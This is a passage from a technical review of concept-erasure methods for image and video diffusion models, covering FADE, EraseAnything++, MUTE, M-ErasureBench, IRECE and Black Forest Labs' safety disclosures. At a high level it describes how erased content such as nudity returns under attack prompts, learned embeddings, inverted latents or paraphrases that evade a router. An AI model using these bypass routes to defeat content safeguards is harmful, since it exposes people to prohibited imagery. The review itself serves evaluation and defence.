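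Xie and colleagues instead plot the average detector score at each frame position over many clips. They distinguish three patterns: a concept that appears only after some point, one that peaks in the middle, and one that grows steadily. But this curve is also an average, so it is flat if the parachute returns at a different moment in each clip.

Their evidence for steady growth is weak. They report that nudity scores drift upward over the clip after negative prompting or SAFREE, but in CogVideoX-2B the curve for negative prompting has a mean of 0.26 and a variance of 0.0001, or a standard deviation of only 0.01. Parachute scores fluctuated much more under these two methods, but stayed flat and close to zero after T2VUnlearning.

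### FADE: a closed-form edit, then a correction for each frame

FADE erases many concepts from one model. Li and colleagues developed it on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 and erased ten objects, five painters' styles and nudity together.

**Redirecting keys and values.** The first stage is UCE's closed-form edit, solved for all 16 concepts at once, with an extra term that keeps the new matrices close to the old ones. It takes about a minute. (The paper puts "the held-out nine" objects on the preservation list, which can't be right when the edit erases all ten.)

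**Motion paraphrases.** A video prompt is likely to mention a parachute that drifts or unfolds, and the text vectors for such phrases differ from the vector for "parachute" alone. FADE therefore replaces the target's vector $c$ in the formula with an average over the name and four paraphrases, such as "parachute drifting":

$$\bar c = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(c + m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4)$$

Each vector comes from the last word of its phrase. For "parachute drifting", that is the vector for "drifting", which includes only as much information about the parachute as the text encoder put there.

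**A strength that depends on the timestep.** Using the edited matrices throughout made textures too sharp, so FADE blends them with the originals in the late denoising steps, which refine texture:

$$W(t) = (1 - a(t))\,W^{\text{old}} + a(t)\,W^{\text{new}}$$

The time $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished clip. $a$ is 1 until $t$ falls to 0.4, then decreases smoothly to 0.6 at $t = 0.2$ and 0.2 at $t = 0$. The blend requires the original matrices at generation time, so a released model would still contain them.

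This first stage alone leaves the targets largely visible in sample frames from Li and colleagues. A direct port of UCE did little better, lowering average recognition of nine objects only from 77.8% to 71.6%. UCE had also failed in Infinity, which likewise combines cross-attention with a T5-family text encoder, so the encoder is a more likely cause of these failures than the attention design.

**The frame-aware LoRA.** The second stage trains a small adapter for each concept, attached to the first feed-forward layer of every block:

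$$h' = Wh + B_0 D_0 h + B_1\big(\phi(f, t) \odot D_1 h\big)$$

The term with $B_0$ and $D_0$ is an ordinary LoRA. The last term adds a correction whose strength $\phi$, between 0 and 1, depends on the frame's position $f$ and the timestep $t$. A network with only 290 parameters computes $\phi$.

Training uses ESD's negative guidance, with the model from the first stage as the teacher, so the adapter only has to remove what the closed-form edit left behind. A second loss repeats the error for the worst frames. With $\delta_f$ for the error in frame $f$,

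$$L_{\text{max}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{f \,\in\, \text{worst 3}} \delta_f$$

Suppose the errors in five frames are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.26, while this loss, which averages the three worst frames, is 0.37, so the bad frame counts for more. The effect is modest because training clips have only five latent frames, and three is most of them. When Li and colleagues used only the worst frame, training became unstable.

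A further loss penalises sudden changes in $\phi$ between neighbouring frames to prevent flicker. Another keeps the adapter from changing predictions for neutral prompts and for prompts about the other 15 erased concepts, so that several adapters can work together.

The gate $\phi$ never receives a frame's content. It can learn that a parachute tends to persist towards the end of clips, but it can't adjust to the particular frame where one reappears.

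**Choosing adapters.** Before generation, a router compares every token of the prompt with every token of each concept's name and takes the highest similarity. The adapter's strength is

$$g = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{similarity} - \tau}{T}\right)$$

For "church", $\tau$ is 0.336 and $T$ is 0.02. A similarity of 0.376 gives a strength of 0.88, and one of 0.27 gives 0.04, which is below the cutoff, so FADE skips the adapter. Because FADE matches single tokens, "An English garden" can trigger the adapter for the English springer, a breed of dog. For the same reason, a prompt that describes a church in other words may not trigger any adapter, leaving only the weak first stage.

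### What FADE achieved with many concepts at once

The table gives the percentage of the target still recognised, for prompts with one erased object and for prompts with two. FVD is the video counterpart of FID.

| Method on Wan2.1-1.3B | One object | Two objects | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.8 | 73.3 | 147.3 |
| UCE | 71.6 | – | 181.2 |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7 | 56.5 | 215.8 |
| ESD-u | 63.5 | – | 253.9 |
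| MACE | 54.0 | – | 210.1 |
| SAFREE | 52.6 | 47.3 | 213.1 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5 | 12.9 | 203.4 |
| FADE | 4.9 | 4.0 | 158.8 |

The tenth object, the tench, is excluded because Wan2.1 draws it as a duck. A vision-language model and human raters ranked the methods they judged in the same order. Recognition rose only slightly as more objects were erased, from 3.1% for one object to 4.9% for ten. In a separate test with 30 celebrities, FADE reduced recognition from 88.6% to 6.4%, while recognition of ten others fell only from 90.8% to 86.1%.

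The lead over T2VUnlearning is less informative than it looks, because T2VUnlearning removed about nine tenths of an object from CogVideoX-2B in its own tests but less than a sixth in this comparison. It was designed to erase one concept at a time, and its published settings are for other models.

FADE worked on other architectures with the same training settings. On five objects, it left 6.3% in CogVideoX-2B, 7.2% in the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 and 9.2% in HunyuanVideo-1.5. Styles were harder to erase, as in earlier video studies. The average similarity between frames and the painter's real works fell from 91% to 35%.

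FADE also reduced nudity on the I2P prompts from 84% of frames to 19%, compared with 42% for VideoEraser. The 84% starting figure is surprisingly high, since the same prompts produced nudity in 4% to 37% of FLUX.1's images. The detector may have counted body parts that aren't explicit. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, 21.6% of attacks still succeeded. No test used prompts written to mislead the router.

The ablation is the best evidence that per-frame corrections matter:

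| Version | Target remaining | Reactivation gap | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 4.9 | 2.7 | 158.8 |
| Without the frame gate | 4.2 | 8.5 | 182.6 |
| Without the closed-form edit | 17.1 | 8.2 | 225.0 |
| One LoRA for all 16 concepts | 1.8 | 0.9 | 729.1 |

Removing the gate slightly improves the average but triples the gap, so the worst frame's average score (the sum of the two columns) rises from 7.6% to 12.7%. The closed-form edit is too weak to use alone, but the adapters work much better on top of it. The single LoRA has the lowest score and the smallest gap only because it wrecked the model, as its FVD shows.

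### EraseAnything++: balancing two gradients

EraseAnything++ replaces EraseAnything's alternating steps with the rule that Z-Erase also uses, which lets each step raise the preservation loss $L_p$ no faster than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows. The limits on single steps add up to a limit on the whole of training:

$$L_p(\theta_t) - L_p(\theta_0) \;\lesssim\; O\Big(\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\alpha_i\Big)$$

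where $\alpha_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$. The bound covers only the concepts in the preservation loss.

On FLUX.1 [dev], the gain over EraseAnything is small:

| Test on FLUX.1 [dev] | EraseAnything | EraseAnything++ |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts, I2P (605 unedited) | 199 | 182 |
| FID on COCO captions | 21.75 | 21.67 |
| CLIP score, 100 erased artists (lower is better) | 20.73 | 20.71 |
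| CLIP score, 100 preserved artists | 26.91 | 27.32 |
| Ring-A-Bell attacks that succeed | 29.4% | 22.9% |

*EraseAnything++* claims the lowest success rates on all four sets of attacks, but its own table lists a lower rate for ESD-x on Ring-A-Bell, at only 11.0%. ReFlux, an attack aimed at models like FLUX.1, still succeeds against EraseAnything++ 86.2% of the time, and slightly less often against MACE. The same paper shows that ESD's weak result of 506 body parts in the first FLUX.1 tests came from ESD-x. ESD-u, the variant meant for nudity, left 312.

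### Anchor and propagate

For video, EraseAnything++ trains Open-Sora 2.0, a flow-matching transformer that uses T5. It first applies the image losses to one frame, the anchor. The general form gives each frame $V_t$ a weight $w_t$:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\big(L_e(V_t) + L_p(V_t)\big), \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

Here $L_e$ is the erasure loss, and the method puts all the weight on the first frame. The second part, propagation, applies the same kinds of loss to the whole clip. Negative guidance acts on the velocity of all frames together, and the penalty on attention to the target's word is an average over frames.

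The stated reason for choosing the first frame is that it is "causally upstream" of the others. This would be true in a model that generates frames in order, but in a model that denoises all frames together, it is true only if the user supplies the first frame as input.

These are the concept drift rates, in percent of initially clean clips:

| Method on Open-Sora | Nudity, detailed prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Objects |
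|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEraser | 12.5 | 5.4 | 14.7 |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.9 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| EraseAnything++, anchor only | 23.6 | 10.9 | 24.4 |
| EraseAnything++ | 7.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Cleaning only the first frame is not enough, since the concept then returns in up to a quarter of clips. T2VUnlearning, which trains on whole clips and has no anchor, comes within two points of the full method, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on every frame. The table has no row for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how often these prompts produce the concept late in a clip without any erasure.

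For the detailed prompts, more than half of the nudity that remains after EraseAnything++ comes from clips that showed it near the start, not from clips where it returned later. The detector flagged 17.3% of all frames. Clips that started clean and failed later can contribute at most 6.5 of those 17.3 percentage points, because they make up at most 7.2% of clips and their first tenth is clean.

The other video comparisons are hard to trust. EraseAnything++ reduced nudity from 58.6% of frames to 17.3%, and left erased objects recognisable in 5.9% of frames. The figures given for T2VUnlearning are 19.7% and 7.6%. But many of the figures for the other methods match those that Ye and colleagues had published for CogVideoX-2B. In the object test, the unedited model, negative prompting, SAFREE and T2VUnlearning score 78.4%, 51.4%, 38.4% and 7.6% in both papers. Two different models are very unlikely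 to agree so closely, so the comparison may be between EraseAnything++ on Open-Sora and the other methods on CogVideoX.

In *EraseAnything++*'s tests, VideoEraser had the highest smoothness score of all methods, 99.1, because its clips hardly moved. It cut the share of clips with real motion from 57.6% to 19.4%, while EraseAnything++ kept it at 55.8%. The high smoothness scores in other video studies therefore don't rule out that erasure froze the scene.

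### What erased video models can still generate

Even a clip that is clean in every frame doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept. Xie and colleagues developed a diagnostic that keeps an erased model's weights fixed and measures how much of the target it can still produce. Each cell gives the detection rate in percent after erasure and then under the diagnostic:

| Target and model | Unedited | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
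|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, CogVideoX-2B | 56.2 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 14.5 → 19.5 | 7.4 → 10.3 |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 35.2 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 38.5 → 58.3 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
| Nudity, Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 45.8 → 51.7 | 18.6 → 31.3 |

All three methods left the models with some capacity to generate the erased concepts. This is expected for the first two, because they never change the weights. The results for T2VUnlearning are more informative. It kept most of its effect in every case and nearly all of it in CogVideoX-5B, but about a quarter of the suppressed nudity came back in Wan.

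Human ratings only partly confirmed these results. For nudity in Wan after SAFREE, the average rating rose from 0.70 to 1.27, about the unedited model's level. Ratings for objects rose after SAFREE but fell after the other two methods. Ratings for two politicians' faces also fell, although face-recognition scores had risen slightly in three of four cases. The evidence for surviving capacity is therefore good for nudity, mixed for objects and weak for identities. A failed recovery doesn't prove that a concept is gone, since it might be recovered with a different test.

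### Movements as targets

Every target so far is something a single frame can show. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tries to erase 20 violent or forceful actions, such as kicking and stabbing. In a scene of a person kicking a door, a successful edit removes the kick but keeps the person, the door and any other movement.

They first looked for the part of Wan2.1 that controls a particular action. Setting the verb's text vectors to zero in every cross-attention layer weakened five of six actions, but not punching. They then shrank the signal that encodes each frame's position in time. This nearly stopped all motion in the clip, including the camera's, so editing that signal can't target a single action.

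Adapting ESD to the cross-attention layers also worked poorly. Training reduced ESD's loss by about 97%, but three of the six actions became no weaker. Liu and Zhang suggest that guidance amplifies whatever trace of the action remains. But guidance does this after any imperfect edit, so this can't be the full explanation. Ye and colleagues found that ESD needs long, detailed training prompts to work in video, so short prompts could have weakened it here too.

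Their own method, MUTE, separates the action from its performer by comparing two predictions at each denoising step. One uses the prompt $c$, for example "a person kicks a door". The other uses $\tilde c$, in which the average of all the prompt's vectors replaces the vector for "kicks". The person and the door are in both, so they largely cancel in the difference:

$$d = v(x_t, c) - v(x_t, \tilde c), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v(x_t, c) - 5\,M \odot d$$

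The gate $M$ is the length of $d$ at each place and frame, divided by its maximum. It is 1 where the verb has the most influence, such as around the leg, and close to 0 in the background. Since $d$ is also small in the background, the correction shrinks with the square of the verb's influence, so a place with a tenth of the maximum influence receives a hundredth of the maximum correction. Where the influence is greatest, MUTE goes well past the neutral prediction, because the encoder has already spread some of the meaning of "kicks" to other words.

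Liu and Zhang used X-CLIP, a video version of CLIP, to score how well each clip matched the action. On Wan2.1, the score fell by an average of 1.24 with MUTE, 1.09 with VideoEraser, 0.50 with T2VUnlearning, 0.33 with ESD and 0.09 with UCE. MUTE beat VideoEraser on 14 of the 20 actions. It failed on choking, where the score rose, and hardly affected elbow and knee strikes. On CogVideoX-2B, the average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and the scores for six actions rose.

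The score is noisy. For punching, MUTE's reduction is 3.81 in the main comparison and −0.08 in the smaller comparison with ESD. The lead of 0.15 over VideoEraser means little beside such differences. An ablation on five actions raises a further doubt:

| Version | Fall in action score | LPIPS from original clip |
|---|---|---|
| MUTE | 1.84 | 0.70 |
| Without the gate | 1.97 | 0.69 |
| Neutral prompt only | 1.53 | 0.65 |
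| Random direction of the same size | 1.19 | 0.50 |

A random disturbance achieves almost two thirds of the effect, so any change to the clip could cause much of the fall. Generating from the neutral prompt achieves most of the rest. The gate has no measurable benefit, although Liu and Zhang report that backgrounds contain artefacts without it. An LPIPS of 0.70 means the frames differ greatly from the originals, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the scene is preserved.

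Human judgements support MUTE more strongly. Seventeen volunteers compared it with VideoEraser on one clip per action. They preferred MUTE's suppression of the action in 57.9% of judgements and VideoEraser's in 12.1%, with the rest tied. For visual quality, the figures were 82.4% and 7.6%. In the sample clips, a person who kicked a door before erasure stands calmly in front of it afterwards, and one who stamped on a box bends over it instead.

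MUTE adds about 47% to generation time and has to find the word for the action in the prompt. If a prompt describes a kick without naming it, MUTE has nothing to neutralise and generates the clip as usual.

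## FLUX.1 Kontext and image-to-video models: concepts supplied by a picture

A user who uploads a picture doesn't have to name or describe the target. For example, they can give an editing model a picture of a cartoon character and ask for "this character on a beach". Most erasure methods act on words that identify the target or learn from prompts that contain them, and this prompt has no such words.

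### How FLUX.1 Kontext takes in a picture

FLUX.1 Kontext edits pictures and places their contents in new scenes. Black Forest Labs built it by further training a FLUX.1 text-to-image checkpoint on millions of examples, each with a starting picture, an instruction and the desired result. The user's picture, or reference image, passes through the same autoencoder as any other image and becomes a sequence of tokens, which the model appends to the noisy tokens of the new image. Batifol and colleagues also tried adding the reference image as extra channels, but this worked less well in early experiments.

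The top left corner of the reference would normally have the same position as the top left corner of the new image. To keep them apart, the model gives every token three coordinates:

$$\text{new image: } (0, h, w), \qquad \text{reference image } i\text{: } (i, h, w)$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the row and column. The first coordinate works like a time index, as if the reference were a frame from another moment. The model now predicts a velocity $v_\theta(x_t, y, c)$, where $y$ is the reference, and the flow-matching loss is otherwise unchanged. Only the new image contains noise, and every block can attend to the clean reference at every denoising step.

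For a 512 by 512 image, a reference of the same size and a 256-token prompt, the sequence has 1,024 + 1,024 + 256 = 2,304 tokens. The prompt makes up 11% of them and the reference 44%, so a picture has much more room than a prompt to specify what the model should draw, although these shares don't measure how much attention the tokens receive.

### How a video model takes in a first frame

An image-to-video model generates a clip that begins with the user's picture. One common design keeps the first latent frame clean and adds noise only to the rest:

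$$x_t^{(1)} = x_0^{(1)}, \qquad x_t^{(f)} = (1-t)\,x_0^{(f)} + t\,x_1^{(f)} \quad \text{for } f > 1$$

Another design pads the picture's latent with blank frames to match the clip's length and stacks it on the noisy latent as extra channels. In both designs, attention across frames carries the picture's contents into the rest of the clip. In a layout like CogVideoX's, the picture would fill one of 13 latent frames.

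Newer products accept more than one picture. Black Forest Labs says that FLUX 3 Video users can supply the first frame, both the first and last frames, or up to ten images to guide the clip. The model can also continue an existing clip, according to Cloudflare's *FLUX 3 Video*.

### Why an edit to words may not act

ESD's formula shows the problem. With the reference added to every prediction, the training target becomes

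$$v_{\text{tgt}} = v_{\theta^*}(x_t, y, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\,v_{\theta^*}(x_t, y, c) - v_{\theta^*}(x_t, y, \varnothing)\,]$$

The bracket contains only the change that the target's name makes to the prediction when the model already has the picture $y$. If the picture shows the character, the name may add almost nothing. The bracket is then close to zero, and the edited model learns to match $v_{\theta^*}(x_t, y, \varnothing)$, which draws the character. One could instead compare predictions with and without $y$ and reverse the picture's contribution, but that would also reverse the background, the lighting and everything else the user wants to keep.

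Edits to attention have a similar limit. Suppose a position in the new image gives 10% of its attention to the character's name, 50% to the reference and 40% to other tokens. If an edit removes the attention to the name, the other weights grow to total 100%, and the reference's share rises to 56%.

Text and images interact inside the model through joint attention and the shared weights of the single-stream blocks. An erasure method trained on text could therefore also weaken a concept supplied by an image, but its training loss isn't designed for this.

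### Copying, completing and transforming

How much erasure can help depends on what the uploaded picture already contains:

| | Uploaded picture | What the model has to add | Would removing its knowledge of the target help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Shows the target, such as a trademarked character | A new pose or setting | Very little |
| Completing | Shows part of the target, such as the character's ears above a wall | The rest of the target | Yes |
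| Transforming | Is harmless, such as a photo of a clothed person | The prohibited content | Yes |

Batifol and colleagues trained Kontext to reproduce characters and objects from a reference image, including ones it has never seen. A model with no stored knowledge of a trademarked character could therefore still copy it. To prevent copying, a system has to recognise the character and refuse the request or change the character, so it needs some of the knowledge that erasure is supposed to remove. Unified models have the same conflict between removing the ability to draw a concept and keeping the ability to recognise it.

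Completing a partial picture is a better test of what a model retains, because the model has to generate the missing parts itself. Transforming a picture can do the most harm to real people, because the model can add nudity to a photo of an identifiable person. The uploaded photo is ordinary, so a filter that checks only the upload won't catch this.

### M-ErasureBench: three kinds of input

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured how often erased concepts return when the input isn't just text. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler, a 2024 method that adds small modules trained to resist attack prompts. They ran every experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They targeted ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and used an object detector to check for them in the generated images.

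Besides text prompts, the benchmark has two kinds of input derived from pictures. A learned embedding is the vector for an invented word, optimised to match a reference picture. An inverted latent is the starting noise obtained by running a sampler backwards from a picture, so generation begins with traces of that picture instead of random noise. Someone can prepare either input with the erased model or, if its weights are unavailable, with the original public model.

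The table gives the percentage of images that contain the erased concept. The inverted latents use an empty prompt.

| Input | Prepared with | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | – | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | – | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding | Original model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding | Erased model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
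| Inverted latent | Original model | – | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent | Erased model | – | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler's training against attack prompts protects it from Ring-A-Bell and from embeddings fitted on the original model, but offers almost no protection against inverted latents. When users prepare the latent with the erased model, the concept returns in over 92% of images with an empty prompt. The rate can drop to not much above 50% when the prompt names the concept, as one would expect if the edit responds mainly to the word.

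Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods break the link between text and image but don't fully remove the concept. The learned embeddings are better evidence for this than the inverted latents. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, far too few to store a picture, so the model must supply most of what it draws. This isn't proof, because the technique for learning embeddings was invented to teach models new subjects. A learned embedding might lead the model to combine wings and metal into an airplane even if the airplane concept had been removed.

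An inverted latent has 16,384 numbers, as many as the encoded picture. Running a deterministic sampler backwards and then forwards with the same network and prompt roughly reproduces the original picture, regardless of what the network has learned about its subject. The rates above 92% could therefore come mostly from copying. The benchmark doesn't include the right control, which would be a model trained without pictures of airplanes.

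The same reasoning could explain the gap between UCE and ESD when the latent comes from the original model. UCE changes only how the model responds to text, so with an empty prompt the edited network behaves almost identically to the original and reconstructs the picture. ESD may change the unprompted prediction more, which would spoil the reconstruction. If so, ESD's 57.3% doesn't show that it removed more knowledge.

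### IRECE: replacing part of the image with noise

The paper also proposes a defence called IRECE, which intervenes once, at an early denoising step. It adds up the cross-attention maps for the target's name over all layers and applies a threshold to get a mask $M$ of the places where the target seems to be. It then replaces the latent there with fresh noise $\xi$:

$$x_t^* = (1 - M) \odot x_t + M \odot \xi$$

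The erased model continues from $x_t^*$ without the traces of the target in that region, so it has to fill in that region itself. In the hardest test, with latents from the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. The abstract's figure of "up to 40%" understates these reductions, which range from 40.5 to 57.8 percentage points. In the sample images, airplanes and ships mostly disappear, while cats and dogs turn into something else.

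IRECE needs a model that can still locate the target. In the main description, the attention maps come from the unedited Stable Diffusion, but the detailed algorithm uses the erased model when the attacker has access to it. If an operator must keep the unedited model to run IRECE, anyone who obtains the whole system also gets a model that can generate the target. As with DVE, an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can leave IRECE out.

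These results are only indirect evidence about editing transformers. FLUX.1 has attention maps that show where a word affects the image, so a version of IRECE is conceivable. But in Weng and colleagues' test the picture enters once, as the starting noise, while Kontext keeps the clean reference tokens in the sequence at every step. If IRECE replaced part of the new image with noise, the model could copy the target from the reference again at the next step. A version for Kontext would probably have to mask the reference as well.

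### Differential Vector Erasure in editing

DVE checks the velocity that the model predicts after combining text and image, so it might detect a target that no word mentions. Zhang and colleagues tried DVE with FlowEdit, a technique that edits pictures with an ordinary text-to-image model. They used FLUX.1 [dev], which takes no reference tokens, rather than Kontext.

FlowEdit needs a source prompt $c^{\text{src}}$ that describes the original picture and a second prompt $c^{\text{new}}$ that describes the desired one. At each step it adds noise to the original to get $z^{\text{src}}$, and adds the changes made so far to get $z^{\text{new}}$. The edit then follows the difference between two velocities:

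$$u_{\text{edit}} = u(z^{\text{new}}, c^{\text{new}}) - u(z^{\text{src}}, c^{\text{src}})$$

Whatever the two share cancels, so those parts of the picture do not change. DVE corrects only the first velocity, using anchor and target predictions at $z^{\text{new}}$.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this can remove something the user never asked to change. The direction from target to anchor was $(0, 4)$. Suppose the original picture shows the target and has the velocity $(3, -2)$, while the new prompt asks for a different background and gives $(5, -2)$. Without DVE, the edit is $(2, 0)$, which changes the background and leaves the target alone. With the editing settings $\gamma = 3$ and $\tau = 0$, DVE corrects the new prompt's velocity to $(5, 4)$, and the edit becomes $(2, 6)$, which also moves the picture towards the anchor.

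Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to 0 for editing, compared with −15 in their text-to-image tests, so DVE applies its correction more often, including in some harmless cases. Each step also needs four predictions, twice as many as FlowEdit alone. For objects and nudity, FlowEdit runs for 24 of the 28 steps. For styles, it runs for only six of those 24, and ordinary generation with DVE completes the other 18, so the original picture constrains the result less.

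The main paper's evidence is a figure of sample edits in which DVE blocks targets that the new prompt requests and removes some that were already in the original picture. The figure shows that the method can work on concepts supplied by a picture, but it includes no success rate and no measure of how often DVE spoils a harmless edit.

Moving DVE to Kontext could also create a new problem, because all three of DVE's predictions would use the same reference image. If the model copied that image regardless of the prompt, the anchor and target predictions would be nearly equal, and the direction between them would carry little information.

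### Testing clips that start from a picture

T2VUnlearning, CLEAR, CleanVideo, FADE and EraseAnything++ tested nudity and object erasure with text prompts. Their results don't show whether erasure works in image-to-video generation, where the user may supply the target concept in the first frame.

Some of the existing measures would need to change. A per-frame average would count the supplied frame as a failure if it showed the target, although the model didn't generate that frame's content. The concept drift rate leaves out any clip whose first frame already shows the target, so it would exclude every case of copying. It does work for cases of transformation, where a harmless first frame leads to prohibited content later.

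EraseAnything++ uses the first frame as its anchor during training, but in image-to-video generation the input picture fixes that frame, so the model cannot erase anything from it. A useful test would start clips from pictures showing the whole target, part of the target, or a harmless scene, and report results for the later frames separately for each type of picture.

### What Black Forest Labs discloses

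Black Forest Labs does say that its concept suppression covers image inputs. For FLUX.1 Kontext, Batifol and colleagues mention classifier-based filtering and adversarial training against sexual images of people without their consent and images of child sexual abuse. NVIDIA's page for the model includes a longer statement from Black Forest Labs. The company filtered sexual content from the pre-training data, then fine-tuned the model in several rounds, "inhibiting certain behaviors and concepts in the trained model". Third parties tested 21 checkpoints of the [pro] and [dev] versions with text prompts alone and with uploaded pictures. The company claims "very high resilience" for the final models but gives no rates.

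Black Forest Labs disclosed more about FLUX.2. Its model card for the 32-billion-parameter open-weight version, *FLUX.2-dev*, describes tests with text alone, one reference image and several reference images. Using several images adds a risk because images that are each lawful can be combined into an unlawful one. The final evaluation before release used about 2,800 prompts.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) covers five FLUX.2 models and names Cinder as the outside tester. Cinder used nearly 4,000 prompts, and human labellers judged the images and noted how a model avoided a violation, for example by ignoring the request, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. The company reports that its safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, and that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight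 models.

Both comparisons are relative because the published chart scales every model's rate to that of the worst one, HunyuanImage-3.0. A tenfold difference could therefore mean 40% against 4% or 4% against 0.4%. Cinder also tested models on only text attacks or only image attacks if they couldn't do both, which makes the rates less comparable. It tested the models throughout fine-tuning and distillation, so some of the reduction could come from distillation.

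Anyone with access to the FLUX.2 [dev] weights can test how the model behaves now, but outsiders can't repeat the before-and-after comparison because the company released the model after its safety fine-tuning. The company also hasn't said which concepts it suppressed, with what loss or in which layers, so no one outside it can compare its method with ESD or GEM. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources, no training code and no peer-reviewed paper for FLUX.2. ActiveFence's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* confirms that the firm attacked FLUX models with hundreds of prompts and that the findings informed retraining, but ActiveFence, like Cinder, was working for the developer.

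Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation couldn't measure how well the suppression survives fine-tuning or an added LoRA. It expects the suppression to be harder to undo than in other models, but gives no test result. Outside researchers could check this claim on the open weights. The claim matters because Jiang and colleagues had already recovered erased content from edited FLUX.1 models.

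Less is public about FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs (2026) announced it in July as one model trained jointly on images, video and audio. In a training-data summary, Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that the image collection contains more than a billion pictures and that "safety-filtered" datasets are among its main parts. The open-weight image version, FLUX 3 Image Klein, went through internal misuse tests and an independent safety assessment before release, according to the company's statements in kv.by's *Немецкая компания Black Forest Labs представила ИИ-модель FLUX 3 Image Klein*. This Russian-language news report gives no results from either.

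FLUX 3 Video, the version that animates a user's picture, isn't among the open-weight models Black Forest Labs lists. As with other closed generators, researchers who test it through the company's service can't tell whether a concept has been erased or filtered.

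## Sparse autoencoders and activation steering across architectures

Whether a concept comes from a word or an uploaded picture, the model has to represent it in its activations before drawing it. Activation steering changes these activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. UCE relies on separate cross-attention layers, which some newer generators lack. Activation steering seems to avoid this problem because every model has activations. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, call their method "model-agnostic" for this reason.

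The arithmetic of activation steering works on any list of numbers, so it carries over to other architectures. The directions, thresholds and strengths it uses are specific to one network, and researchers have to find them again for each new one.

### Splitting an activation into features

Networks tend to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so usually no single number stands for "horse". A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activation $x$ as a longer list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild $x$ from that list:

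$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative features to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activation, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The training loss is

$$L = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \alpha\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

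The first term in the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction. The second trains features that have stopped firing to reconstruct what the others missed, so that they don't stay unused. Nobody labels the features in this basic version, so researchers find out afterwards which concepts each one responds to.

Take an invented activation, $(4, 5)$, and an autoencoder with three features and no offsets:

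$$W_{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0 \\ -0.75 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & -1 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The encoder gives $z = (5, 2, 0)$. Suppose that the first feature responds to horses, the second to grass and the third to water. The decoder returns $5 \cdot (0.8, 0.6) + 2 \cdot (0, 1) = (4, 5)$, the original activation. Switching off the horse feature leaves $(0, 2)$, which is only the grass. Some erasure methods go further and multiply the feature by a negative number:

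| Multiplier for the horse feature | Rebuilt activation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | $(4, 5)$ | 6.4 |
| 0 (switched off) | $(0, 2)$ | 2.0 |
| −0.75 | $(-3, -0.25)$ | 3.0 |
| −20 | $(-80, -58)$ | 98.8 |

The two negative multipliers are settings that SAEParate and SAeUron, two published methods, chose for erasing horses.

### SAeUron: features inside the U-Net

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the outputs of cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for objects and one for styles. They chose the blocks by disabling each in turn and checking which removals degraded objects or styles most. Each block outputs a 16 by 16 grid of 1,280-dimensional vectors. The autoencoders encode each vector as 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active. On one RTX A5000 GPU, training took 28 hours for objects and 59 for styles.

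To find the features that belong to a target, SAeUron compares their average activation $\mu_i$ on data with the target, $D_c$, and without it, $D_{\neg c}$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

The division keeps features that are active everywhere from dominating. SAeUron needed one feature for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object. At every denoising step, it encodes the vector at each position. If a selected feature's activation there is above its average, the method multiplies it by $\gamma\,\mu_i(D_c)$, with $\gamma$ negative. (The table above uses $\mu_i = 1$.) It then decodes the result and adds back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

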